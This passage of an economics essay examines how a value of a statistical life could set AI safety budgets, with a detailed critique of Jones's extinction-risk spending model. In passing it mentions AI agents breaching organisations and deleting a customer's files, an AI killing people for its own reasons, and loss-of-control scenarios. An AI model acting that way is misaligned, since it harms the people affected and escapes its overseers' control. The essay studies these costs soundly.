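DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* uses $12.6 million, with a range of $7.4 million to $18.4 million for testing how much the choice of VSL affects the results. The EPA has used about $11.7 million, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. The $10 million in the running example is on the low side for an American agency.

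British agencies use a similar measure, the value of a prevented fatality. The Department for Transport puts it at a little over £2 million, or roughly $3 million, about a fifth of the American DOT's figure. Britain's lower incomes explain only part of the gap. The method probably explains more, because the British figure comes from surveys. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed wage studies from several countries in 2003 and found VSLs from $200,000 to $69 million. According to the NRC, the highest estimates tended to come from Britain.

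Agencies also disagree about age. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often values each year of life instead of each life, and the NRC found that the FDA had used values between $100,000 and $532,000 per year of life. Under this method, a death at 80 counts for much less than a death at 20. The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to give children twice the adult VSL, but it returned to a single figure in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

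### How the NRC adds lives to property

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a dollar value on radiation exposure, which may cause cancer years later, so that it can add the harm to people's health to the cost of a wrecked reactor.

It measures exposure in person-rem. A rem is a unit of dose, and natural sources give the average American about 0.3 rem a year. If 1,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, the total is 100 person-rem. The NRC assumes that each person-rem causes 0.00058 expected cancer deaths, or about one death per 1,700 person-rem, and multiplies this by its VSL:

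0.00058 × $12.6 million ≈ $7,300 per person-rem

In 1975 the NRC's commissioners found studies with values from $10 to $980, concluded that there was no consensus, and adopted $1,000 as an interim value. The NRC raised this to $2,000 in 1995 and to $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) in its latest full revision. One regulation, on equipment that limits routine releases, still contains the interim $1,000.

Suppose a safety measure cuts a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident by one in 100,000. The accident would expose the public to 2 million person-rem, do $10 billion of damage outside the plant and cost $5 billion inside it. These figures are invented, but the steps follow the NRC's guidelines:

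| Harm averted | Size in an accident | Value of the measure per year |
|---|---|---|
| Public radiation dose | 2 million person-rem | $146,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $10 billion | $100,000 |
| Costs inside the plant | $5 billion | $50,000 |
| Total | | $296,000 |

Over 20 remaining years, at a discount rate of 7%, the measure is worth about $3.2 million. Without the radiation dose, it would be worth $1.6 million. If the measure cost $2 million, a regulator who counted only property would therefore reject it, while one who also counted lives would require it.

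The dose value also helps when data are poor. In 1992 the NRC considered a rule for industrial gauges that contain radioactive material, without knowing how much exposure the rule would prevent. It calculated that the rule would justify its cost if it prevented 347 person-rem a year. Each incident exposed a worker to an estimated 2.6 rem, so the rule had to prevent incidents at about 133 of roughly 3,000 gauges each year. NRC staff thought this was easily achievable and recommended the rule.

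In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026, *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*). Plants could still compare the cost of protective measures with the value of the dose they avert to justify them, but would not have to analyse expected public doses below 0.025 rem a year.

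This threshold could leave out the small, widely spread risks that suit the VSL best. A dose of 0.02 rem to each of 100,000 people totals 2,000 person-rem, worth $14.6 million at the NRC's own value. Actual releases are usually much smaller.

AI regulators have no equivalent of the person-rem. The NRC can convert a measured dose into expected deaths because researchers have spent decades studying people exposed to radiation. No one has a similar coefficient for contact with a faulty AI system, and the VSL can't be used to estimate one because it only puts a dollar value on each expected death.

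### A large risk to one person

Wage studies observe small, separate risks that workers have more or less accepted. An AI accident could differ in every one of these respects.

Someone who accepts $1,000 for a one in 10,000 risk of death will probably not accept $5 million for a one in two risk, and most people could not pay $5 million to avoid one. As a risk grows, the sum that people demand for bearing it rises without limit, but the sum they can pay to avoid it is limited to what they own. The method becomes less reliable even at a 1% risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates in an interview with Gilson (2026) about human extinction. That is more than a year of American output per person, which is about $86,000.

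OMB tells agencies not to apply the VSL to an identifiable person or to very large changes in one person's risk. The NRC likewise does not use its dose value for exposures that could kill someone soon afterwards.

How well the VSL suits the invented developer depends on who might die. Its accident risk amounts to an average of 10 deaths a year. If the victims could be any of 10 million users, each user faces a one-in-a-million risk every year, and avoiding it is worth $10 to each user. That is close to the kind of risk that economists have measured. If the victims would all be among the 1,000 neighbours of a chemical plant that the AI controls, each neighbour faces a 1% risk every year. The VSL gives the same total of $100 million a year in both cases, but for the neighbours it is little better than a guess. A regulator would do better to limit the risk that any one person may face.

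### Many deaths at once

An analyst who multiplies deaths by a VSL treats one accident that kills 500 people the same as 500 accidents that kill one person each, although many people dread the single disaster more.

There are practical reasons to treat deaths in a disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths. A disaster can fill every hospital in a region, so that patients with unrelated illnesses die too. It can wipe out a family or a town, and the extra pay workers accept for personal risks doesn't measure how much they would value preventing that. It can also come with a wider breakdown, such as a long power failure.

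A regulator could respond by counting each death in a large accident twice. In the running example, that would raise the best budget from $143 million a year to $176 million. But more people may die overall. If the regulator valued preventing a death at $20 million in disasters and $10 million elsewhere, it would spend $18 million to prevent one death in a disaster but refuse to spend $11 million to prevent one on the roads, even though each victim loses as much. It seems better to estimate the extra harm from a disaster, such as overcrowded hospitals, and add it separately than to multiply the value of each disaster death by an arbitrary number.

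### Risk without consent

A roofer gets extra pay for the danger, but a bystander killed in an AI accident may never have used the product or earned anything from it.

The lack of consent affects the price, because people usually demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it. If someone would pay $500 to avoid a one in 10,000 risk of death but would want $2,000 to accept it, the VSL is $5 million by the first measure and $20 million by the second. The lower figure suits people who have to buy their own safety, but the higher one seems fairer when a company creates a new risk for people who were safe without it.

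A higher price does not fully answer the objection. Suppose the hypothetical developer could earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model early, but doing so would raise the chance of its accident by one percentage point. Total expected harm would rise by $195 million, including the value of five expected deaths. The release would pass a cost-benefit test, even though the developer would keep the gain and nobody would have asked the people at risk.

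Defenders of the method reply that a society makes thousands of such decisions, and that most people benefit overall if each decision produces more gains than losses. This is a reasonable defence of rules for roads and power stations, which nearly everyone uses. It is weaker when the same people keep bearing the risks while others get the benefits, and people who die cannot benefit from later decisions. The NRC warns that its totals may not show who gains and who loses, and asks analysts to report this alongside the totals.

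The NRC also uses cost-benefit tests only for safety improvements beyond "adequate protection" of the public, which it must ensure whatever the cost. An AI regulator could do the same by setting a maximum risk that no developer may exceed, then using the VSL to decide how far below that maximum a developer should reduce its risk.

### Victims in poor countries

People with less money can pay less for safety, so VSLs are lower in poor countries. The NRC assumes that a 10% rise in real income raises the VSL by about 5%, though it uses this only to update its American VSL over time. If the same relationship held between countries and the American VSL were $10 million, a country with a tenth of American income would have a VSL of about $3.2 million. If the VSL were proportional to income, it would be $1 million.

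Companies sell AI services worldwide, so this could affect a developer's choices. If all 500 deaths happened in the poorer country and each counted as $1 million, the best budget would fall from $143 million to $106 million. The developer would have reason to protect its poorer customers less, or to test risky products on them first.

Economists have good reason to use local values when local people pay, because a poor country that adopted American safety standards might have to give up clinics or clean water that would save more lives. This argument fails when a foreign developer pays, because the money saved by a smaller safety budget goes to its shareholders rather than to the people at risk. A developer in a rich country should therefore use one VSL for everyone its product might kill. American agencies already use the same VSL for American citizens of all incomes.

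### Refusing to set a price

In January 2026, with a rule on gas turbine emissions, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses it avoids by limiting ozone and fine-particle pollution. Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It still counts the cost to industry, which is about $22.6 million a year for this rule, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution’s Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*.

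Avoided deaths had been the main benefit of such rules. In 2024 the EPA projected that a tighter limit on fine particles would prevent 4,500 early deaths and bring net benefits of up to $46 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution’s Cost to Health* (2026). At $10 million per death avoided, preventing 4,500 deaths is worth $45 billion.

Critics accused the agency of valuing a life at zero, but an EPA spokesperson told Hirji that the agency still considers health without putting a price on it. The legal effect may also be smaller than the headlines suggested. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that Congress told the EPA to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against a dollar value for health. The dollar estimates come from a separate review that presidents have required, but these estimates can still influence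 which rules an administration pursues.

Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave the figure out. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could publish a range, as it has before. Researchers outside the agency still make such estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates the harm from extra air pollution after the repeal of US standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

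Defenders of the VSL add that a regulator's decisions imply a price for preventing a death even if the regulator refuses to set one. Suppose a regulator rejects a $100 million safeguard that would prevent 20 deaths and approves another at the same price that would prevent four. If the safeguards are otherwise alike, the regulator has treated preventing a death as worth less than $5 million in the first case and at least $25 million in the second. Approving the first safeguard instead would have saved 16 more people for the same money.

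An implied price doesn't always reflect how much the regulator thinks should be spent to save a life. The regulator may have lacked the legal power to require the first safeguard, or doubted that it would work. But an explicit VSL makes it easier to notice when two decisions are inconsistent and to ask why.

For the invented developer, the choice of VSL changes the best budget as follows, if the developer counts everyone's losses:

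| Value of each death | Value of 500 deaths | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths left out | $0 | $101 million |
| $1.2 million (lost earnings) | $0.6 billion | $107 million |
| $3 million (roughly the British figure) | $1.5 billion | $115 million |
| $10 million (the running example) | $5 billion | $143 million |
| $14.2 million (DOT) | $7.1 billion | $158 million |

The choice of American figure affects the budget less here than the decision to count the deaths at all. Raising the value from $10 million to DOT's $14.2 million adds $15 million a year to the budget, while leaving the deaths out removes $42 million.

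The yearly chance of an accident is about 1% with a budget of $101 million and 0.74% with a budget of $143 million. The larger budget therefore prevents about 1.3 more deaths a year on average, along with $37 million of other losses. Subtracting those losses from the extra spending leaves a cost of about $4.5 million per death prevented. A developer that declines to put a dollar value on the deaths stops at $101 million, and so chooses not to prevent them at that cost.

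## Extinction risk valued life by life

An analyst can also value extinction by multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of people alive. Even a small chance that AI kills everyone then has an enormous expected loss. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses this method to estimate how much of its income a country should spend on making extinction less likely. Its main estimate is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

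Jones considers the danger that someone might use AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or that an AI more capable than people might kill them for reasons of its own. He compares both with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least as large. He concedes that 4% may not have been the right amount, so he builds a model to calculate the best amount directly.

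### Consumption or safety

In the model, each person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest, c. The function u(c) is the person's utility, or satisfaction, from consuming c. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, β discounts that value to the present, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction once everyone has spent x. The person chooses x to maximise

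u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is what the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the benefit of spending that dollar to make extinction less likely. This is the marginal rule with the value of a life in place of the repair cost.

Jones assumes that risk falls exponentially towards a floor, because some of it may be impossible to remove:

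δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−ax)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. His main estimate uses these values:

- The chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger arrives in ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year.
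- People discount the future at about 1% a year and give no weight to future generations.

An average American is about 40 and has about 40 years left, of which 30 will remain when the danger arrives. That reduces the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to 135, and discounting reduces it to 122, the figure used in the calculation.

If s is the share of GDP that people spend each year, the first-order condition becomes

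e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)²

The 6.93 is ten years of spending multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2. The last term is there because halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much, as in Weitzman's example with η = 2. At s = 0.158, both sides come to about 3.0, so Jones has solved his equation correctly.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

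The equation has a mistake in its units. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person 1.58 years of consumption and cuts extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at 122 years of consumption, that cut is worth only 0.41 years of consumption, so people would pay almost four times what it is worth to them.

Jones's own figures show the same problem. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. An optimal budget can't be larger than the total loss it might prevent, yet his adds up to 158% of a year's GDP.

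The mismatch arises because Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. Counting ten years of both divides the right side of the equation by ten. The right side then starts at 0.42, which in the Gordon–Loeb model's terms means that the first dollar prevents 42 cents of expected loss. It falls as s rises, while the left side is never below 1, so the best amount to spend is zero.

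A rougher calculation gives the same answer. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. For the United States, that means spending about $31 trillion to save, on average, 850,000 of 340 million people. The cost is $36 million per life, more than three times the VSL that Jones uses.

Even after the correction, some spending on AI safety is worthwhile under Jones's other assumptions once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. His ten-year results are in effect correct for risks ten times as large as the ones he states. The best budget is therefore 15.8% of GDP for a 10% chance of extinction and 8.3% for a 5% chance, whereas he gives 8.3% for a 0.5% chance.

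### Ten million simulations

Because his inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove ranged from 0% to 99%.

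The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

These figures come from a March 2025 draft, and later accounts are consistent with them. The August slides give an average of 8%, and in January 2026 Gilson reported slightly more than 8%. In the abstract of the published book chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considered.

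The mismatch in units affects the simulations too. Jones gives a simple condition for spending nothing:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is the willingness to pay, in years of GDP, to remove all of that risk. His main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so he recommends spending. If the risk or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, the result would be 0.6 and he would recommend no spending. If the cost covers the same years as the benefit, T drops out and the main case gives 0.3. By a rough estimate, the recommended spending would then be zero in about five runs in six, instead of one in three.

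Even with the right units, averaging the best budget from each run does not give the best budget overall, because a government has to choose one amount before it knows which run describes the real world.

The hypothetical developer's best budget is $143 million a year if its safeguards work as expected and zero if they do nothing. If both cases are equally likely, each dollar prevents on average half as much loss as it would if the safeguards were certain to work. The best budget is then $43 million a year, which is less than the average of the two budgets, about $72 million.

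The average can also be too low. If an analyst considers accident risks of 0.2% and 5% equally likely, the best budgets for each risk average $138 million. The best single budget is the $181 million calculated earlier, because money that would be wasted if the risk were 0.2% prevents a great deal of harm if it is 5%.

### What experts say about the risk

Jones defends his 1% as cautious by citing *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean estimates were above 10%.

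The survey is a weak basis for a ten-year figure. Its main question set no deadline, so a researcher who expected a disaster in 2090 could also have answered 5%. The question also combined human extinction with a permanent and severe loss of power over the future. People could survive the second outcome, and a method that counts deaths cannot value it. The averages were far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

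Forecasters who answered more precise questions gave lower numbers. In 2022, more than 200 people spent four months on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The online post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists their estimates of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people:

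| By the end of | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Jones's 1% is close to the risk the specialists expected by 2050, nearly three decades after the tournament. The superforecasters' figure for 2050 is a thirtieth of his, and at that risk he would recommend spending nothing, even with his original units. Both sets of forecasts are four years old, and AI has improved a lot since then.

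Individual experts disagree even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists published estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). It also cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%, about three percentage points of which come from AI. Forecasters on such sites have little reason to predict extinction, because if it happened, nobody would be left to score their forecasts.

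### What asteroid defence implies about the value of a life

The economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should spend much more on AI risk, but doubts that the value of a statistical life (VSL) shows how much people would pay to prevent extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) looked at what the United States pays to prevent a different disaster that could kill everyone.

She puts the yearly chance of the Earth being hit by an asteroid that could end civilisation at one in 700,000, and by one that could destroy a city at one in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so a city-destroying asteroid would hit it about once in a million years. The two risks add up to about 2.4 in a million per year.

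In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that this work halved the risk. Over ten years, that is a cut of 12 in a million for each of 340 million Americans, or about 4,080 lives on average. She generously estimates the cost at $3 billion:

$3 billion ÷ 4,080 ≈ $0.75 million per life

This is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

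Some of the gap comes from her method. She treats an asteroid that hits an American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Leaving those asteroids out reduces the lives saved to about 2,400 and raises the cost per life to $1.2 million. But she also counts only ten years of a benefit that she thinks may be permanent, and only American lives. If the larger asteroids would kill everyone on Earth, the same $3 billion saved about 58,000 lives at roughly $50,000 each.

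As with the smoke alarm, a low price is also weak evidence of a low value, because Congress might have been willing to pay more for asteroid defence. Chevalier addresses this by assuming that a second $3 billion would have saved as many lives as the first. If so, Congress declined to save more lives at $0.75 million each. But once engineers know how to deflect an asteroid, another test may add little, and Congress could have stopped for that reason. She acknowledges that such adjustments would raise her figure, though she thinks it would remain low.

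Perhaps people mind extinction less than the same number of separate deaths. Extinction leaves no bereaved families, and some philosophers doubt that it would be bad at all. Growiec and Prettner argue that people mind it more. Humanity can recover from individual deaths because survivors have children, so evolution may have made people more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to an equal risk that each person faces separately.

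Chevalier's other explanation is that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence and 60% wanted it to be a top priority, so low spending doesn't seem to reflect a lack of interest. AI spending is even harder to judge, because nobody can calculate the risk from an object's path, as they can with an asteroid.

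### Who would pay

Jones treats society as one person who pays for safety and receives all of the benefit. Countries are more like the ten developers that could share their safeguards. Each country would gain if all of them paid, but each has reason to let the others pay.

Chevalier sees this pattern in asteroid defence, where the United States and Europe pay for almost everything and other countries benefit without contributing. The temptation to free-ride is greater with AI because building it is profitable. If America slowed its developers to reduce the risk, another country might speed up to take their customers, which could cancel the benefit.

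No country can keep protection from extinction for itself, which also weakens the comparison with Covid. People who stayed at home during the pandemic protected themselves first, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first.

The result of Jones's calculation can reverse depending on how many lives a government counts. If spending a year of American GDP lowered the risk for everyone on Earth by a quarter of a percentage point, it would save about 20 million people on average, at $1.5 million each. At a VSL of $10 million, that would be well worth the cost, but only to a government that values foreigners' lives as highly as Americans'.

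### Cheaper ways to save lives

A safeguard can cost less than the VSL per life saved and still be a poor use of money. A commenter on the post about the tournament points out that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, saves a life for about $5,000, less than a thousandth of the $7 million VSL used in the post.

In his slides, Jones says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI risk. At $5,000 per life, the same money would save 20 million lives. In practice, only a small part of it could go to bed nets, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year.

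A $100 billion programme that cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save about 8 million lives worldwide on average, at $12,000 each. That is more than bed nets cost per life saved, but cheap by the standards of any rich country's regulators. Under Jones's far less favourable assumptions, the first $100 billion would lower the risk by only about one in 90,000, which works out to roughly $26 million per American life saved.

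Nobody has good evidence on which of these is closer to the truth. A commenter on another online post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, notes that many people working on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse, and fears that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm. In Jones's formula, more spending always lowers the risk, so it cannot account for this possibility.

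Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones and Chevalier presented their work, thinks the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI down sharply. The main loss would then be the benefits people miss by getting better AI later, which could be worth much more than any research budget.

### A price for everyone

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put a single price of $600 trillion on extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). About 6.4 billion people were alive then, so his figure comes to less than $100,000 per person.

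The *Playbook* gets its $550 trillion by averaging Posner's number with an estimate of the world's total wealth, which would have to be about $500 trillion to give that result. Counting wealth treats extinction as a loss of assets, which is close to valuing the world at replacement cost. But most buildings and machines would survive a pandemic that killed everyone, and nobody would be left to miss or replace the rest.

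Stix and colleagues used economic damage to place their scenarios on a graph and sort them into three groups: small deviations, losses of control that people can contain at great cost, and extinction. They needed a figure for extinction only for this purpose, not to set a budget, and any very large figure would have put extinction in the last group.

At $10 million each, 8.1 billion lives come to $81,000 trillion, almost 150 times the *Playbook*'s figure. If the VSL were proportional to income, the average would be closer to $1.7 million, because the average person has about a sixth of an American's income. The total would still be about 25 times the *Playbook*'s. Nobody could pay such a sum, so it makes sense only when multiplied by a small change in probability.

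Suppose the invented developer also had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing extinction, and its safeguards reduced that chance at the same rate as its other risk. The best budget would rise from $143 million a year to $278 million at Posner's price, or to $914 million at $10 million per life. The second price is 135 times the first, but the budget is only about three times as large, because each further $100 million halves the remaining risk and so removes less risk than the $100 million before it.

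### Future generations

All these life-by-life calculations leave out people who have not been born. Philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it caused, because it would also prevent trillions of future lives. Their view that the long-term future should be a main concern today is called longtermism.

Counting every future life in full would justify almost any expense. If extinction would prevent ten trillion lives, lowering its probability by one in a million would save ten million of them on average. At $10 million each, those ten million lives would be worth $100 trillion, almost as much as the world produces in a year.

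In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would require so much from people alive now. They argue that governments don't need that argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

The post about the forecasting tournament applies their method. It converts the superforecasters' estimates into expected American deaths, values each at $7 million and discounts them at 3% a year. A 1% relative reduction in the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 would be worth $3.4 billion to the United States, and $89 billion to an actor that valued every life in the world equally. The post's author thinks programmes cheap enough to pass this test probably exist, but does not name one or estimate its cost.

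Jones also says his result holds without counting future generations. With matching units, that is no longer true of his main case, where the best budget is zero. He tests a modest allowance for the future by adding one more population the size of today's, with each life worth twice that of a living 40-year-old. This raises his best budget from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With the units corrected, it raises the best budget from zero to about 4.9%, so whether to spend anything at a 1% risk can depend on whether future people count.

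The VSL offers little help in deciding how much to count people who don't exist yet, because they have no wages to study. The discount rate can also determine the answer almost unnoticed, since at 3% a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today.

### Whether to build the AI at all

Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner also ask when it would be better not to build it. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and has to choose between two futures. Without AI in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With AI in charge it grows by 30% a year, but there is a probability p that everyone dies immediately. If W₀ is the total discounted welfare in the first future and W₁ is the welfare in the second if people survive, the highest risk worth taking is

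p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

In their main case, which has a discount rate of 3%, this is 0.28%.

The extinction risk the planner accepts depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner use 1.5. If θ is 1, the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction, and if it is 2, only about one in 87,000. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so faster growth can add only the utility that remains below it, while extinction would take away all utility.

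In Growiec and Prettner's main case the ceiling is 2, and people today are already at 1.99. This is because they measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. That would be right if a person could live on about $1 a year. With a minimum of $1,000 a year, the same formula would give a tolerable risk of about 9%, more than 30 times as high.

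They also find that the planner would accept certain extinction in exchange for faster growth only if it were at least 196 years away. At a 3% discount rate, welfare after that point makes up about 0.28% of the total, the same share that the planner would risk losing immediately. The planner accepts the end of humanity because it is distant, which many people would take as an argument against the discount rate.

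Growiec and Prettner find that if society can't stop AI, it should pay a great deal for safety. With θ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would be paying out of an economy growing by 30% a year, so after about seven years the remaining 12.5% would be more than people consume today.

In his slides, Jones describes an earlier calculation that includes lower mortality, a benefit Growiec and Prettner leave out of their main case. If AI only raised growth to 10% a year, people with θ at 2 or 3 would accept at most about a 2% risk of extinction. If it also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate, even people with θ at 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. A selfish person may care little whether they die from cancer or from AI, and so may accept some risk from AI in exchange for a lower risk from disease.

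This reasoning works only if extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would not accept a one-in-four chance of extinction in exchange for a lower death rate now.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Growiec and Prettner's percentages are so much higher than Jones's partly because they are the most that people would pay to remove a risk completely, while Jones calculates how much to spend on safeguards that may remove only part of it. People would pay less for a partial reduction, just as a patient who would give up half their income for a certain cure might pay nothing for a drug that hardly works.

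Even within Jones's model, changing one input can move the best budget from nothing to a large share of GDP. Each row below changes one input of his main case, with costs and benefits covering the same ten years:

| Change to the main case | Value of the risk removed by the first dollar | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.42 | Zero |
| Risk of 0.03% instead of 1% | $0.01 | Zero |
| Risk of 5% | $2.12 | 8.3% of GDP |
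| Chevalier's value of a life | $0.04 | Zero |
| A year's GDP removes 90% of the removable risk instead of half | $1.41 | 1.4% of GDP |
| One future population counts | $1.55 | 4.9% of GDP |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, two people who disagree moderately about several of them can reach very different results. Better forecasts might narrow the range of risk estimates, but how much weight to give foreigners and future generations is a moral choice.

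The effect of spending has the least evidence behind it. Researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance of extinction, but Jones had no estimate of the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. His simulations therefore drew that share uniformly from almost the whole range between 0 and 100 percent.

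## Losses the developer does not pay for

In the running example, an accident costs $19.5 billion, of which $15 billion falls on people and firms other than the developer. A manager who counts only the developer's $4.5 billion should spend nothing on safeguards, while one who counts everyone's losses should spend $143 million a year. In practice, the size of this gap depends on how much of the harm to others the developer ends up paying for through its customers, its investors or the courts.

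### How far self-interest goes

An accident can cost a developer more than repairs and an interruption, because customers may not return. Anthropic warns of lost customer trust as well as liability and regulatory costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company took in $16.96 billion from July to September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, losing a tenth of its sales for five months would cost it $2.8 billion. If the invented developer lost the same amount on top of its $4.5 billion, its total loss would be $7.3 billion, just above the loss at which its first dollar of safety spending pays for itself.

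Shareholders have even more to lose. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 1% fall would cost their owners $11 billion. If an accident did $11 billion of lasting damage to the invented developer's value, on top of the $4.5 billion, a manager acting only for shareholders should spend about $110 million a year on safeguards, more than three-quarters of the budget that would be best for everyone.

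Developers do spend money on safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July, though a draft of its prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, and 6% of that is roughly $250 million. Some of this work also makes the models more useful, so Anthropic might pay for it even if accidents cost it nothing.

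The argument from self-interest is weakest when the victims are not customers. A company can change suppliers if its supplier's agent deletes its files, but Hugging Face could not protect itself from OpenAI's agents that way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that markets do least to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm people who never bought the product. He also expects a very bad accident to damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, as Three Mile Island damaged the nuclear industry's. The developer responsible would bear only part of that damage.

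Investors may not react strongly to accidents either. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, yet in November it sold shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. This is weak evidence, because the breaches were small and investors may have judged correctly that they would cost the company little.

Competition also discourages caution. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. The blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a sign that the company will not slow down unless its rivals do too.

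### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

Many companies build products on a model rented from a developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) asks how much each would spend on safety if it cared only about profit. His example is competing travel agencies that use the same developer's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers.

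The developer first chooses how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency may add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect safety, n is the amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot, and β measures how quickly more data helps. Tsoy notes that this has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's breach-probability functions. The developer's data counts for less than the agency's own because it fits the agency's work less closely.

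Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the combined profit of the agencies and the developer. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so the agency can sell more, partly by taking customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but combined profit doesn't rise when a customer moves from one agency to another.

Suppose there are five agencies, their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and β is 1. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency aims for 53% more safety data than would be best for industry profit. But this is about 3% less than would be best for the industry and its customers together, even before counting any harm that accidents do to customers.

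More competition can also lower safety. With two agencies instead of five, each would aim for about 21% more safety data, because each would sell more and so save more by reducing accidents.

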